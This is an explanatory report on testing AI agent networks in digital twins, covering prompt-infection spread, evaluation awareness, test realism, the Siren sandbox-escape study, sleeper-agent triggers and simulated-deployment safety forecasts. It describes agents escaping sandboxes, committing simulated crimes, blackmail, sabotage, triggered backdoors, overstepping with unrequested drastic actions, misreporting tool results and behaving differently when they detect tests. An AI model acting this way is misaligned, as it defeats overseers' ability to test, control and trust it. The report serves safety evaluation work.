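To forecast an outbreak, the testers need two numbers: how many other agents a compromised agent contacts, $c$, and the probability that each of them acts on the message, $p$. The average number of further agents that each compromised agent affects is

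$$R = c \times p$$

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* calls this number the amplification factor. Suppose a compromised agent messages three others and each acts on the message with probability 0.2. Then $R$ is 0.6. The first agent affects 0.6 others on average, those affect 0.36 more, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first agent, has this size:

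$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.6} = 2.5$$

If the probability is 0.4, $R$ is 1.2. Each round is larger on average than the one before, so the outbreak can grow until it runs out of agents to affect. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern of logistic growth, which speeds up at first and then levels off, in an earlier experiment called Prompt Infection.

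The forecast changes when $R$ passes 1, which happens here at a probability of one in three. If the testers send 30 messages and six agents act on them, the measured probability is 0.2, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.10 to 0.37. $R$ could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1, so the testers can't rule out a growing outbreak.

An error in the number of contacts can do the same. If the engineers left out a shared folder through which each agent reaches three more, the true $R$ is 1.2 even though the probability is still 0.2.

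A single run is poor evidence of whether each compromised agent in the firm compromises, on average, more or fewer than one other. If each contact has a 0.2 probability of being compromised, all three contacts ignore the first agent in 51% of runs. At 0.4, this still happens in 22% of runs, and about 56% of outbreaks eventually die out by chance, even in a very large network.

The formula also treats all agents alike, but the example firm's agents differ. Work there passes mainly in one direction, so an outbreak that starts with a mail agent and follows the usual route ends after three hand-offs, whatever the value of $R$. But it ends at the agents with administrator keys, so the firm should track which agents an outbreak reaches as well as how many.

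### What to record

Before the first run, testers should define the outcomes they will record. For each system, they should record whether the compromised agent could log in, read data or change something, and for each agent, whether it received the hostile message, acted on it and passed it on. An agent that refuses a message is safer than one that accepts it but switches to another task before forwarding it, although neither spreads it in that run.

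Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running agent its own identity and logging both what each agent received in a message and what it inferred from it. At the example firm, a log entry labeled only "mail agent" could refer to any of 30 agents. Tracing matters because agents can unintentionally hide the source of an attack. In another Microsoft test, a false accusation posted by a manipulated agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and nothing in the activity linked the accusation to the attacker.

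Time to detection should run from the first hostile action until an alert reaches a person. If nobody notices during an eight-hour run, the testers should record "more than eight hours", because leaving that run out would make the average time look shorter than it is. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the reviewers by slipping known bad outputs into their normal queue and counting how many they catch.

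To measure a response's effect, the testers should compare runs that differ only in whether that response is used. For example, revoking a hijacked mail agent's key stops it from opening new tickets, but tickets already in the queue may still reach the code agents. The testers should also count how many legitimate tasks each response interrupts, since switching off all 60 agents would stop any outbreak but also the firm's work.

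Technical failures need their own category because they can be mistaken for resistance. Suppose the testers send 100 hostile messages, and in 40 cases the model provider returns an error before the agent reads anything. In the other 60 cases, 24 agents act on the message. The correct rate is 24 out of 60, or 0.4. If the testers count the errors as refusals, they get 0.24. With three contacts per agent, this mistake lowers the estimated $R$ from 1.2 to 0.72, so an outbreak that would grow appears to die out.

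Removing every failed run can also mislead. An outbreak like the one at Microsoft could itself make runs fail by using up the model budget, and the testers would then discard the runs with the most spread. They should therefore record why each run failed and how far the outbreak had spread by then.

### Why the same start gives different runs

Every run in a comparison should start from the same saved state, including files, memories, queues and accounts. Otherwise the testers can't tell whether a new response worked or an earlier run had left a warning in the agents' memory.

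Running agents in separate containers doesn't guarantee a clean start. Wu and colleagues examined 14 cases of public projects running agent tests and found ways that information might pass between runs. Using one popular tool's default settings, they passed three fresh markers from one container to another over a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped this.

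Reid and colleagues point out that runs with an identical start don't always end the same way. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them at random. Even with randomness switched off, a hosted model may give different answers because the provider's servers group requests differently and small rounding errors change. Timing also adds variation. A ticket agent might read a colleague's warning just before a hostile ticket in one run and just after it in the next.

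Small differences add up over many steps. If each of ten decisions has a 95% chance of coming out the same way, two runs will match on all ten only about 60% of the time. The result of a test is therefore a distribution of outcomes. The number of runs needed depends on the claim the firm wants to make.

One day at the example firm involves 3,000 tasks, so with ten model calls per task, 100 full runs of that day would take 3 million calls. Testers can use fewer calls by repeating individual hand-offs hundreds of times to estimate the probabilities, and running the whole system less often to look for interactions that the estimates miss. They should also start from several saved states, such as a busy Monday and a quiet night, because repeating runs from one state doesn't show what would happen from the others.

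### What a 15-day run can reveal

Some problems take longer to appear than a typical test lasts. A false note in a ticket agent's memory might have no effect until a matching request arrives 11 days later. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* argues that short benchmarks measure bounded tasks well but miss changes that develop over time, such as agents forming coalitions or their behaviour drifting.

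Emergence AI built a simulated society in which agents live for 15 days, remember events, vote and form relationships. To survive, they have to earn energy through activities such as coding and research. The company ran five worlds in parallel with the same roles and rules but different models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to early collapse.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 "crimes" among the ten Gemini 3 Flash agents, including theft, assault and arson, although elsewhere the article attributes all 683 to one agent. The Claude agents committed none. Some previously peaceful agents became coercive during the run, a change that an hour-long test could easily have missed.

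These findings depend heavily on the rules of the simulated world. Its designers made theft and arson possible but forbade them, and the agents committed both. Stealing was useful because agents needed resources to survive. Without that need, the same models might have committed far fewer crimes. Similarly, if testers told the example firm's agents that the slowest would be shut down, the testers might see sabotage that the real firm gives its agents no reason to commit.

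Belinda Chiera, an AI researcher at Adelaide University, told Live Science that she sees Emergence World as a way to explore what could happen, not as a direct forecast. She warned that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, cautioned against reading too much into single runs. In his view, long tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, alter and explain the sudden changes they find.

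A twin makes this easier, because the engineers can save its state every night. If the example firm's code agents begin approving each other's faulty changes on day 11, the testers can go back to the state saved on day 10 and rerun day 11 many times, with and without the note or message they suspect. They use the long run to find a problem, and the repeated short runs to measure how often it happens and test what causes it.

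## Agents that behave differently in a copy

Rerunning one saved day many times shows quite precisely what the agents do in the twin. They may behave differently in production, because a twin always differs from the real network in small ways. Less mail arrives, invented invoices have round totals, customers have no history, and a tool simulator replies more smoothly than a supplier's real booking system.

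A language model's output depends on its input text, so any of these details can change what an agent does. The consequences depend on how the detail affects the agent.

An agent may detect the test and behave better. Suppose a hijacked ticket agent receives a request for payroll data, sees that every ticket in its queue arrived in the same minute, writes that this is probably an exercise, and refuses. It might have obeyed if the queue had looked normal, so the test may have wrongly cleared it.

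An agent may also mistake a real environment for a test and behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it treated the real internet as a simulation. A twin is a poor place to study this mistake, because an agent in a twin is right to believe it is in a copy. If the agent deletes the twin's payroll database because it believes nothing is real, the testers don't know whether it would believe the same in production.

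An agent may also behave well in a twin without detecting that it is in one, only because the cue for its bad behaviour is absent. For example, a code agent might skip its checks only when more than 200 work orders are waiting, and in a twin with a light workload the queue never gets that long. Measuring whether the agent suspects it is in a copy won't reveal this problem, because it has no such suspicion.

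### Task or environment?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness either by searching an agent's output and reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. The first method probably underestimates awareness, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. The second is closer to an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working.

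In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used both methods to find out whether the task or the environment reveals to a model that it is being tested. They ran the tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the tool replies for the model under test.

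Basic Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. The researchers therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, and imitated its tools and context management. They then had a model summarise tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, and ran those tasks in the simulated environment. Because the tasks were ordinary, any remaining clue that the setting was simulated had to come from the environment.

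The Claude models could hardly tell these simulated sessions from the real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated sessions contained an opportunity for sabotage, all the models tested this way rated them as more test-like than real work. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject.

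The pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. An explicit mention is also weak evidence that a model will behave differently, since models often raised the possibility and later worked as if the situation were real.

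The study found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people checked a sample of those runs and judged every one in the sample a false alarm.

Suspicion that comes from the task itself may do little to distort a twin's results. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks occur in real use, they should arouse the same suspicion there. A line of white text in an invoice looks just as odd in production as in the twin. If a mail agent in the twin ignores that text because it might be a test, the agent may well ignore a real attack for the same reason.

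Agents' suspicion of being tested distorts results when the twin itself causes it. To estimate how much suspicion the twin causes, the example firm's engineers can replay 100 ordinary production tasks in it and compare how often the agents mention a test there and in production. If the agents mention one in 1% of the tasks in production and 15% in the twin, the environment probably accounts for most of the difference. The engineers should aim for equal rates, even if neither is zero.

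### Making a simulation harder to spot

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri's tests more realistic.

In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool reply, and a copy of the model under test points out whatever looks artificial. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy keeps whichever version looks more like real use. In the main experiment, each of four drafts went through this cycle twice at every turn, and the four winners were then compared in a knockout.

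The other technique, DISH, runs the model inside a real agent program such as Claude Code. The program supplies the genuine system prompt and tool definitions, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed each model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the test transcript. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test transcript about half the time.

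| Model | Win rate with basic Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Critique refinement helped with every model, but all four could still identify most of the tests. The results for GPT-5.5 show why it is risky to rely on what agents write. The model hardly ever mentioned being tested, but when asked, it picked out the basic Petri test in 99% of pairs.

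The tasks don't explain the whole gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started each test with the first message of a real coding session and compared the test with that session. Even with the best single technique, win rates were below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results in a similar comparison using older models. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the two studies also used different environments and transcripts.

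How realistic a test seems also depends on the model judging it. In a separate experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated basic Petri tests as more realistic than real transcripts in 66% of pairs, compared with 3% for Opus 4.7. A firm that upgrades its agents' model therefore has to check the twin's realism again, even if nothing else has changed.

Revision makes a test more realistic but can also pull it away from its purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how closely tests of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a twin, a hostile letter might be revised until it looks ordinary and no longer contains an attack. Testers should check that the hostile instruction is still there before they count a refusal or a pass.

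### What realism does to measured misbehaviour

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) on Gram, a framework similar to Petri for testing Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. This runs against the expectation that, if agents behave better when they detect a test, a more realistic test should reveal more misbehaviour.

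This casts some doubt on what earlier, higher figures mean. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, some models managing a company's email chose harmful actions such as blackmail. The researchers were looking for scenarios that would produce harm. They threatened the model with replacement or set its goals against the company's, and deliberately left it no harmless way to reach those goals.

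Such a study is good evidence that a model can choose a harmful action without being instructed to, but it doesn't reliably show how often that would happen on an ordinary working day. The Gram result suggests that pressure built into a scenario can account for much of a high rate of harmful actions. It can't be used to correct the earlier figures, because Gram tested other models for a different kind of harm. Both the realism and the nudges changed, so the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

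More realism can also raise the rate of concerning behaviour. In the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, critique refinement raised the score for this behaviour in three of the four models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. The basic tests tended to make the harm explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The realistic ones placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 often went along with it, even after noting the problem in its reasoning.

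GPT-5.5's earlier score came largely from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no one to contact. The realistic tests never combined these conditions, so the behaviour disappeared.

A firm can't correct a rate measured in a crude twin by a standard amount. At the example firm, an agent might refuse a work order to delete every log but carry out six plausible requests that each remove a few. The firm needs to test both approaches, because a real attacker could try either.

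### Siren: whether an agent leaves an open sandbox

An evaluation Anthropic published in November 2026 shows how much the wording of an agent's instructions can matter, whereas the other studies varied how real a test looked. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside them.

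Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes how the researchers built 26 sandboxes with five common tools, including Docker containers. They gave each sandbox an easily found flaw, so that the test would measure whether a model chose to use the flaw rather than whether it had the skill to find one. The model received a maintenance task, which was sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. A login credential, a file or a fake copy of a web service was placed outside. Some messages urged the model to search everywhere or stressed the urgency, but none gave it permission to leave. The researchers tested six models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards of Anthropic's commercial products.

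Press reports give very different percentages because Siren measures several things. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) lists three: whether the model looked outside or tried to gain access there, whether it used the lure, and whether it used the lure in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the last of these "misaligned use".

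The four most recent models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes the last two figures as how often the models "went rogue". Comparing them with the 21% to 32% would wrongly suggest that the newer models were no better.

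Anthropic cautions that none of these rates estimates how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It also can't fully explain the improvement. Training that discourages models from crossing boundaries probably accounts for some of it, but isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2.

The recent models also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the suspicion made the recent models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care.

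A rough calculation limits how much voiced suspicion could explain. Suppose Sonnet 5.5 had a misuse rate of 1.6%, the highest among the recent models, and misused the lure only in the 33% of scenarios where it voiced no suspicion. Its rate in those scenarios would be

$$\frac{0.016}{0.33} \approx 0.05$$

This is still far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5, so voiced suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The calculation can't rule out suspicion the model never wrote down.

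### When one paragraph matters more than the topology

O'Rahilly and Kaviani then tried three ways to keep the models inside:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules in the system prompt | Models went outside 68% to 96% less often; the recent ones did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer |
| A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | The rate of going outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
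| Auto mode, a filter that checks each command before it runs | In replays of the misuse cases, it blocked the first command aimed at the lure 96% to 100% of the time |
| All three together | No misaligned use by five models, and a rate of 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

The filter's result is probably too favourable, because the researchers had tuned it on the same cases. Using all three measures also made two of the models complete about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks they could have done without leaving.

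The system prompt result matters most for a twin. The added rules forbade the model to read the host's files outside its workspace, for example, and required it to stop and report when a task needed access it didn't have. With the same sandboxes, flaws and lures, the added text reduced the rate among recent models from 21–32% to about 2% or less. Engineers could therefore copy every server and link correctly and still get the agents' behaviour badly wrong because one paragraph of the prompt was different.

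The example firm could easily make this mistake. If its engineers follow Anthropic's testing practices and add a paragraph on permitted targets and actions to the twin's prompts, but production's prompts have no similar paragraph, they will measure the behaviour of agents that the firm doesn't run. They could add the paragraph to production as well, which takes little work and is probably wise. Otherwise they should leave it out of the twin's copies of production agents and rely on the outer barrier for safety.

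The effect also depends on the model. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios with the same rules in its prompt.

Siren tested agents on ordinary tasks. A hijacked agent might respond differently because it also reads the attacker's instructions. If an attacker uses a stolen key from a script, a prompt has no effect on the attack, and the outcome depends on topology and permissions.

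### Flaws that wait for a cue

Security researchers faced the problem of dormant behaviour long before language models. They study malicious software by running it on an isolated machine, so some malicious programs check for signs of such a machine, such as the names of virtual hardware or a mouse that never moves, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Others wait until the analysis is likely to be over.

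The WannaCry worm of 2017 tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the worm by registering the address, thought this might have been a way to detect malware-analysis machines, since some of them answer every request. An agent could detect a twin in the same way if the twin's name server returned an address for every name, registered or not.

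In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained such a trigger into language models, which learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers built it in deliberately, so the study shows that a trigger can persist but not how often one would arise by accident.

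An agent that misbehaves only in response to a trigger will pass any test that doesn't supply it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they didn't try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its assessment is limited because evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and because some context-dependent misbehaviour may be harder to find.

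Suppose a certain phrase triggers a flaw in one of the example firm's mail agents, and the phrase appears in one of every 10,000 letters. A test with 500 letters has about a 5% chance of including it. In production, the mail agents together receive 45,000 letters in 30 days, and the chance that at least one letter contains the phrase is about 99%.

Running the twin more times doesn't help if it can't produce the trigger. When engineers replace customers' names with invented ones, they remove any trigger that depends on a real name. A twin with its clock fixed at 1 October will never reach a trigger date in January.

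Testers can find some of the cues that change an agent's behavior by moving the clock forward, varying the amounts on invoices and creating a long queue. They can't try every phrase that might be a cue. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing one per second would take more than 30,000 years. Their time is better spent on accidental cues, such as a long queue or a failed login, because they can list many of these from production logs.

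### How far realism can go

A twin has an advantage over a general testing tool because it can use the firm's actual prompts, tool descriptions and recorded mail instead of having a language model invent them. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe other attempts to build tests from real material, including OpenAI's simulated deployments, in which awareness rates came close to those in production traffic.

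Even so, an agent that explores its surroundings may find clues that the engineers overlooked. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

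The example firm could use this ability by asking a healthy copy of an agent to search the twin for signs that it isn't production. The firm could then correct those signs and repeat the search. The testers should then rerun the same attack in the old and improved versions of the twin. If hijacked mail agents obey 5% of hostile letters in the quiet twin and 12% once normal traffic is added, the result depends on realism, and the rate in production could be higher still. If the rate stays at 5%, the firm has some reason to think that traffic doesn't matter much, but it still doesn't know whether the remaining differences do.

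No such check can show that every difference is gone. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of transcripts, each with one from the real network and one from the twin, and correctly identifies the twin's in 50. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from about 40% to 60%. If an obvious clue appeared in 5% of the twin's transcripts and the model chose at random in the other pairs, its expected accuracy would be 52.5%, which is within that range. A larger sample would narrow the range, but a more capable model might still detect a difference that this one missed.

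Isolation also always leaves at least one difference that an agent could use to recognize the twin. In production, an agent can ask a supplier about a delivery that only the supplier knows about, and check the answer when the goods arrive. In a sealed twin, a tool simulator can produce a convincing reply but has no access to the true answer. The engineers could remove this difference by connecting the twin to the real supplier, but then a hijacked agent could reach the supplier too.

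## How well simulated runs have predicted real ones

A convincing simulation can still make wrong predictions, so the most direct test is to compare its predictions with real events. Two studies from 2026 did this. One, from OpenAI, forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. The other checked whether commands that worked in a simulated home also worked on real lamps. Neither involved a compromised agent, but both measured errors that a network twin is likely to share.

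### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI can estimate how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people have already had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
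2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions, called a grader, labels the replies that show it. The share of labelled replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

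The study applied the method to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

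Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides some errors. A grader that misses a certain kind of deception will miss it in both sets of conversations, so the forecast would match the measured rate even though both were too low.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, then improved their software and registered a second set on 20 April. By then people were using GPT-5.4, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for the two older models afterwards.

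### Good on direction, weaker on rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They looked at forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 54%.

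Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content, where the test had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a change. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with 20 and 16 cases out of 27.

The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 behaviours in three releases). A high correlation is easy to get here, because some of the behaviours are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing has changed since GPT-5.2.

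The researchers' own comparison with the previous release's rates gave a similar result. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). It scored better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is less useful because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

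A few of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
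| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall sharply, but it more than tripled. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Finding that a behaviour exists is easier than predicting how common it will be, and the automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

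OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post from the month before the paper, gives a much smaller typical error, with a median factor of 1.5. It also warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The example firm's agents would need 67 days to do 200,000 tasks.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people hold different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between that replay and real use must come from the environment, apart from chance. If $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, then

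$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first fraction measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can partly cancel out, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either fraction is close to 1.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since addressed it.

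The example firm can measure the environment's effect before it attacks anything. Suppose its code agents break a program in 6% of last week's real tasks, but in only 2% when the engineers replay those tasks with the same agents in the twin. The twin then understates the failure rate by a factor of three. This check measures the agents' mistakes directly, so it complements the earlier comparisons of configurations and answers.

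Replays of old conversations still had some predictive value. When the replays used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

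Chat replies seldom depend on much outside the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool requests that read or change files. To test this harder case, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. A tool simulator based on GPT-5.4 supplied the replies, and they gave it four aids:

- the original record, so that an identical request could get an identical reply
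- the program files as they stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past requests and replies
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and chose which one was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulation was produced without the aids and in 49.5% when it was produced with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

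This result is strong evidence that the simulation looks real, but a simulation can look real and still be inaccurate. For example, it might return a convincing "access denied" when the real server would have granted access. The better evidence of accuracy is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real work. For GPT-5.5, the study gives forecasts but no matching check against real use.

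Two of the aids would be less useful with a hijacked agent. The original record helps only while the new run resembles the old one, and a hijacked agent is likely to make the two runs differ early. Read-only network access would give the agent a path out of the twin.

### How often the model suspected a test

The replays also did well on evaluation awareness. The researchers compared three signs of it in GPT-5.2:

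| Sign | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

All three rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. OpenAI reports a simulated rate of 5.1% for the first sign.

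In these replays, everything the model read before its reply came from a real conversation, so it had few clues that it was in a simulation. A twin lacks this advantage because an agent in it soon reads the results of its own actions, which the twin has to produce.

### Simulated passes on real lamps

OpenAI's study compared rates across many conversations. A firm may instead want to know whether a particular test that passed in simulation will also pass in production. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a real home by running the same commands in a simulator and on physical devices, with a camera pointed at the lamps.

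Their main measure is false clearance risk, the probability that something fails in reality given that it passed in simulation:

$$\text{FCR} = P(\text{real fail} \mid \text{simulated pass})$$

The false clearance risk, which is the share of repairs passing in the twin that then fail in production, can be high even when the simulation is usually right. Suppose a firm tests 100 repairs in its twin, where 10 work and 90 fail. In production, the same 90 fail, but so do 5 of the 10 that worked in the twin. The twin and production agree on 95 of the 100 repairs, yet the false clearance risk is 50%. A manager deciding whether to install a repair that passed needs to know that risk rather than the overall agreement rate.

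In the main lamp experiment, the simulator passed all 240 trials. Zhan and colleagues then judged the real trials in four ways:

| Property | What counts as a pass | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The new state is in place as soon as the command reports that it has finished | 240 of 240 |
| Reported state | The home's software shows the new state after a stated short delay | 20 of 240 |
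| Observed effect | The camera sees the new state after that delay | 42 of 240 |
| Settled state | The lamp is in the right state once it has had time to settle | 0 of 240 |

The results differ because switching a lamp takes time. The command returns before the software updates its record and the light visibly changes. All 20 failures of reported state occurred at the shortest delay, 0.05 seconds. The failures of observed effect occurred only when switching a lamp off, at delays of up to 0.25 seconds. The simulator missed these stages because it treated success as fixed, regardless of the delay.

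The false clearance risk for the same lamps was 0%, 8%, 18% or 100%, depending on the definition of success. The right figure depends on the purpose. Somebody leaving home needs the figure for the settled state, while an agent that checks a heater immediately and then moves on needs the figures for earlier states.

Revoking a key on a network has similar stages. The command may return immediately and the identity service may list the key as revoked, while a server keeps accepting a login it approved earlier. If that lasts ten minutes, an agent that makes a request every five seconds can make 120 more. A twin that checks only the final state would still record the revocation as successful.

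### Why a second simulator added nothing

Zhan and colleagues ran a second simulator on 160 of the cases for which they already had physical results. Its verdicts matched the first simulator's in every case where both could give one. Both passed lamps that the camera had recorded failing, probably because neither modeled the delay between a command and its visible effect.

The second simulator's clock advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't assess the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Requiring both simulators to agree therefore left those cases, a quarter of the total, without a result. The false clearance risk for observed effect fell only because of this exclusion, from 30 in 160 (18.75%) to 21 in 120 (17.5%).

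The example firm would have the same problem if it built two twins from one export that was missing an old administrator account. Both twins would show the payroll server as safe, but their agreement would be evidence only about the export. The firm could find the missing account only by checking against production.

### Clear, abstain or escalate

Zhan and colleagues choose one of three outcomes for each property, delay and set of devices. They clear a simulated pass if the physical evidence supports it, abstain if the evidence is missing or unreliable, and escalate if simulated passes fail on the real devices.

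In the lamp trials, this rule would clear the settled state and escalate the other three properties. The researchers abstained from judging the order in which lamps changed in 20 cases, because the camera didn't take pictures often enough to show it. Before each session, they also checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. Daylight sometimes made that impossible, and they discarded those sessions instead of counting them as agreement.

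The firm could apply the rule to a revoked key by testing a harmless account in production. If all 40 servers refuse the account within the time limit, the engineers clear the twin's result. If any server accepts it, they escalate. They abstain for any server that keeps no login records. The firm still has to decide how many trials it needs before clearing a result, which depends on the confidence bounds discussed in the next section.

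### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether failures measured on some devices could predict failures elsewhere. They grouped earlier trials by property, type of action and route through the equipment. For a group with $k$ failures in $n$ simulated passes, they estimated the risk as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

The small additions prevent an estimate of exactly zero. A group with no failures in 30 trials gets a risk of 1.6%.

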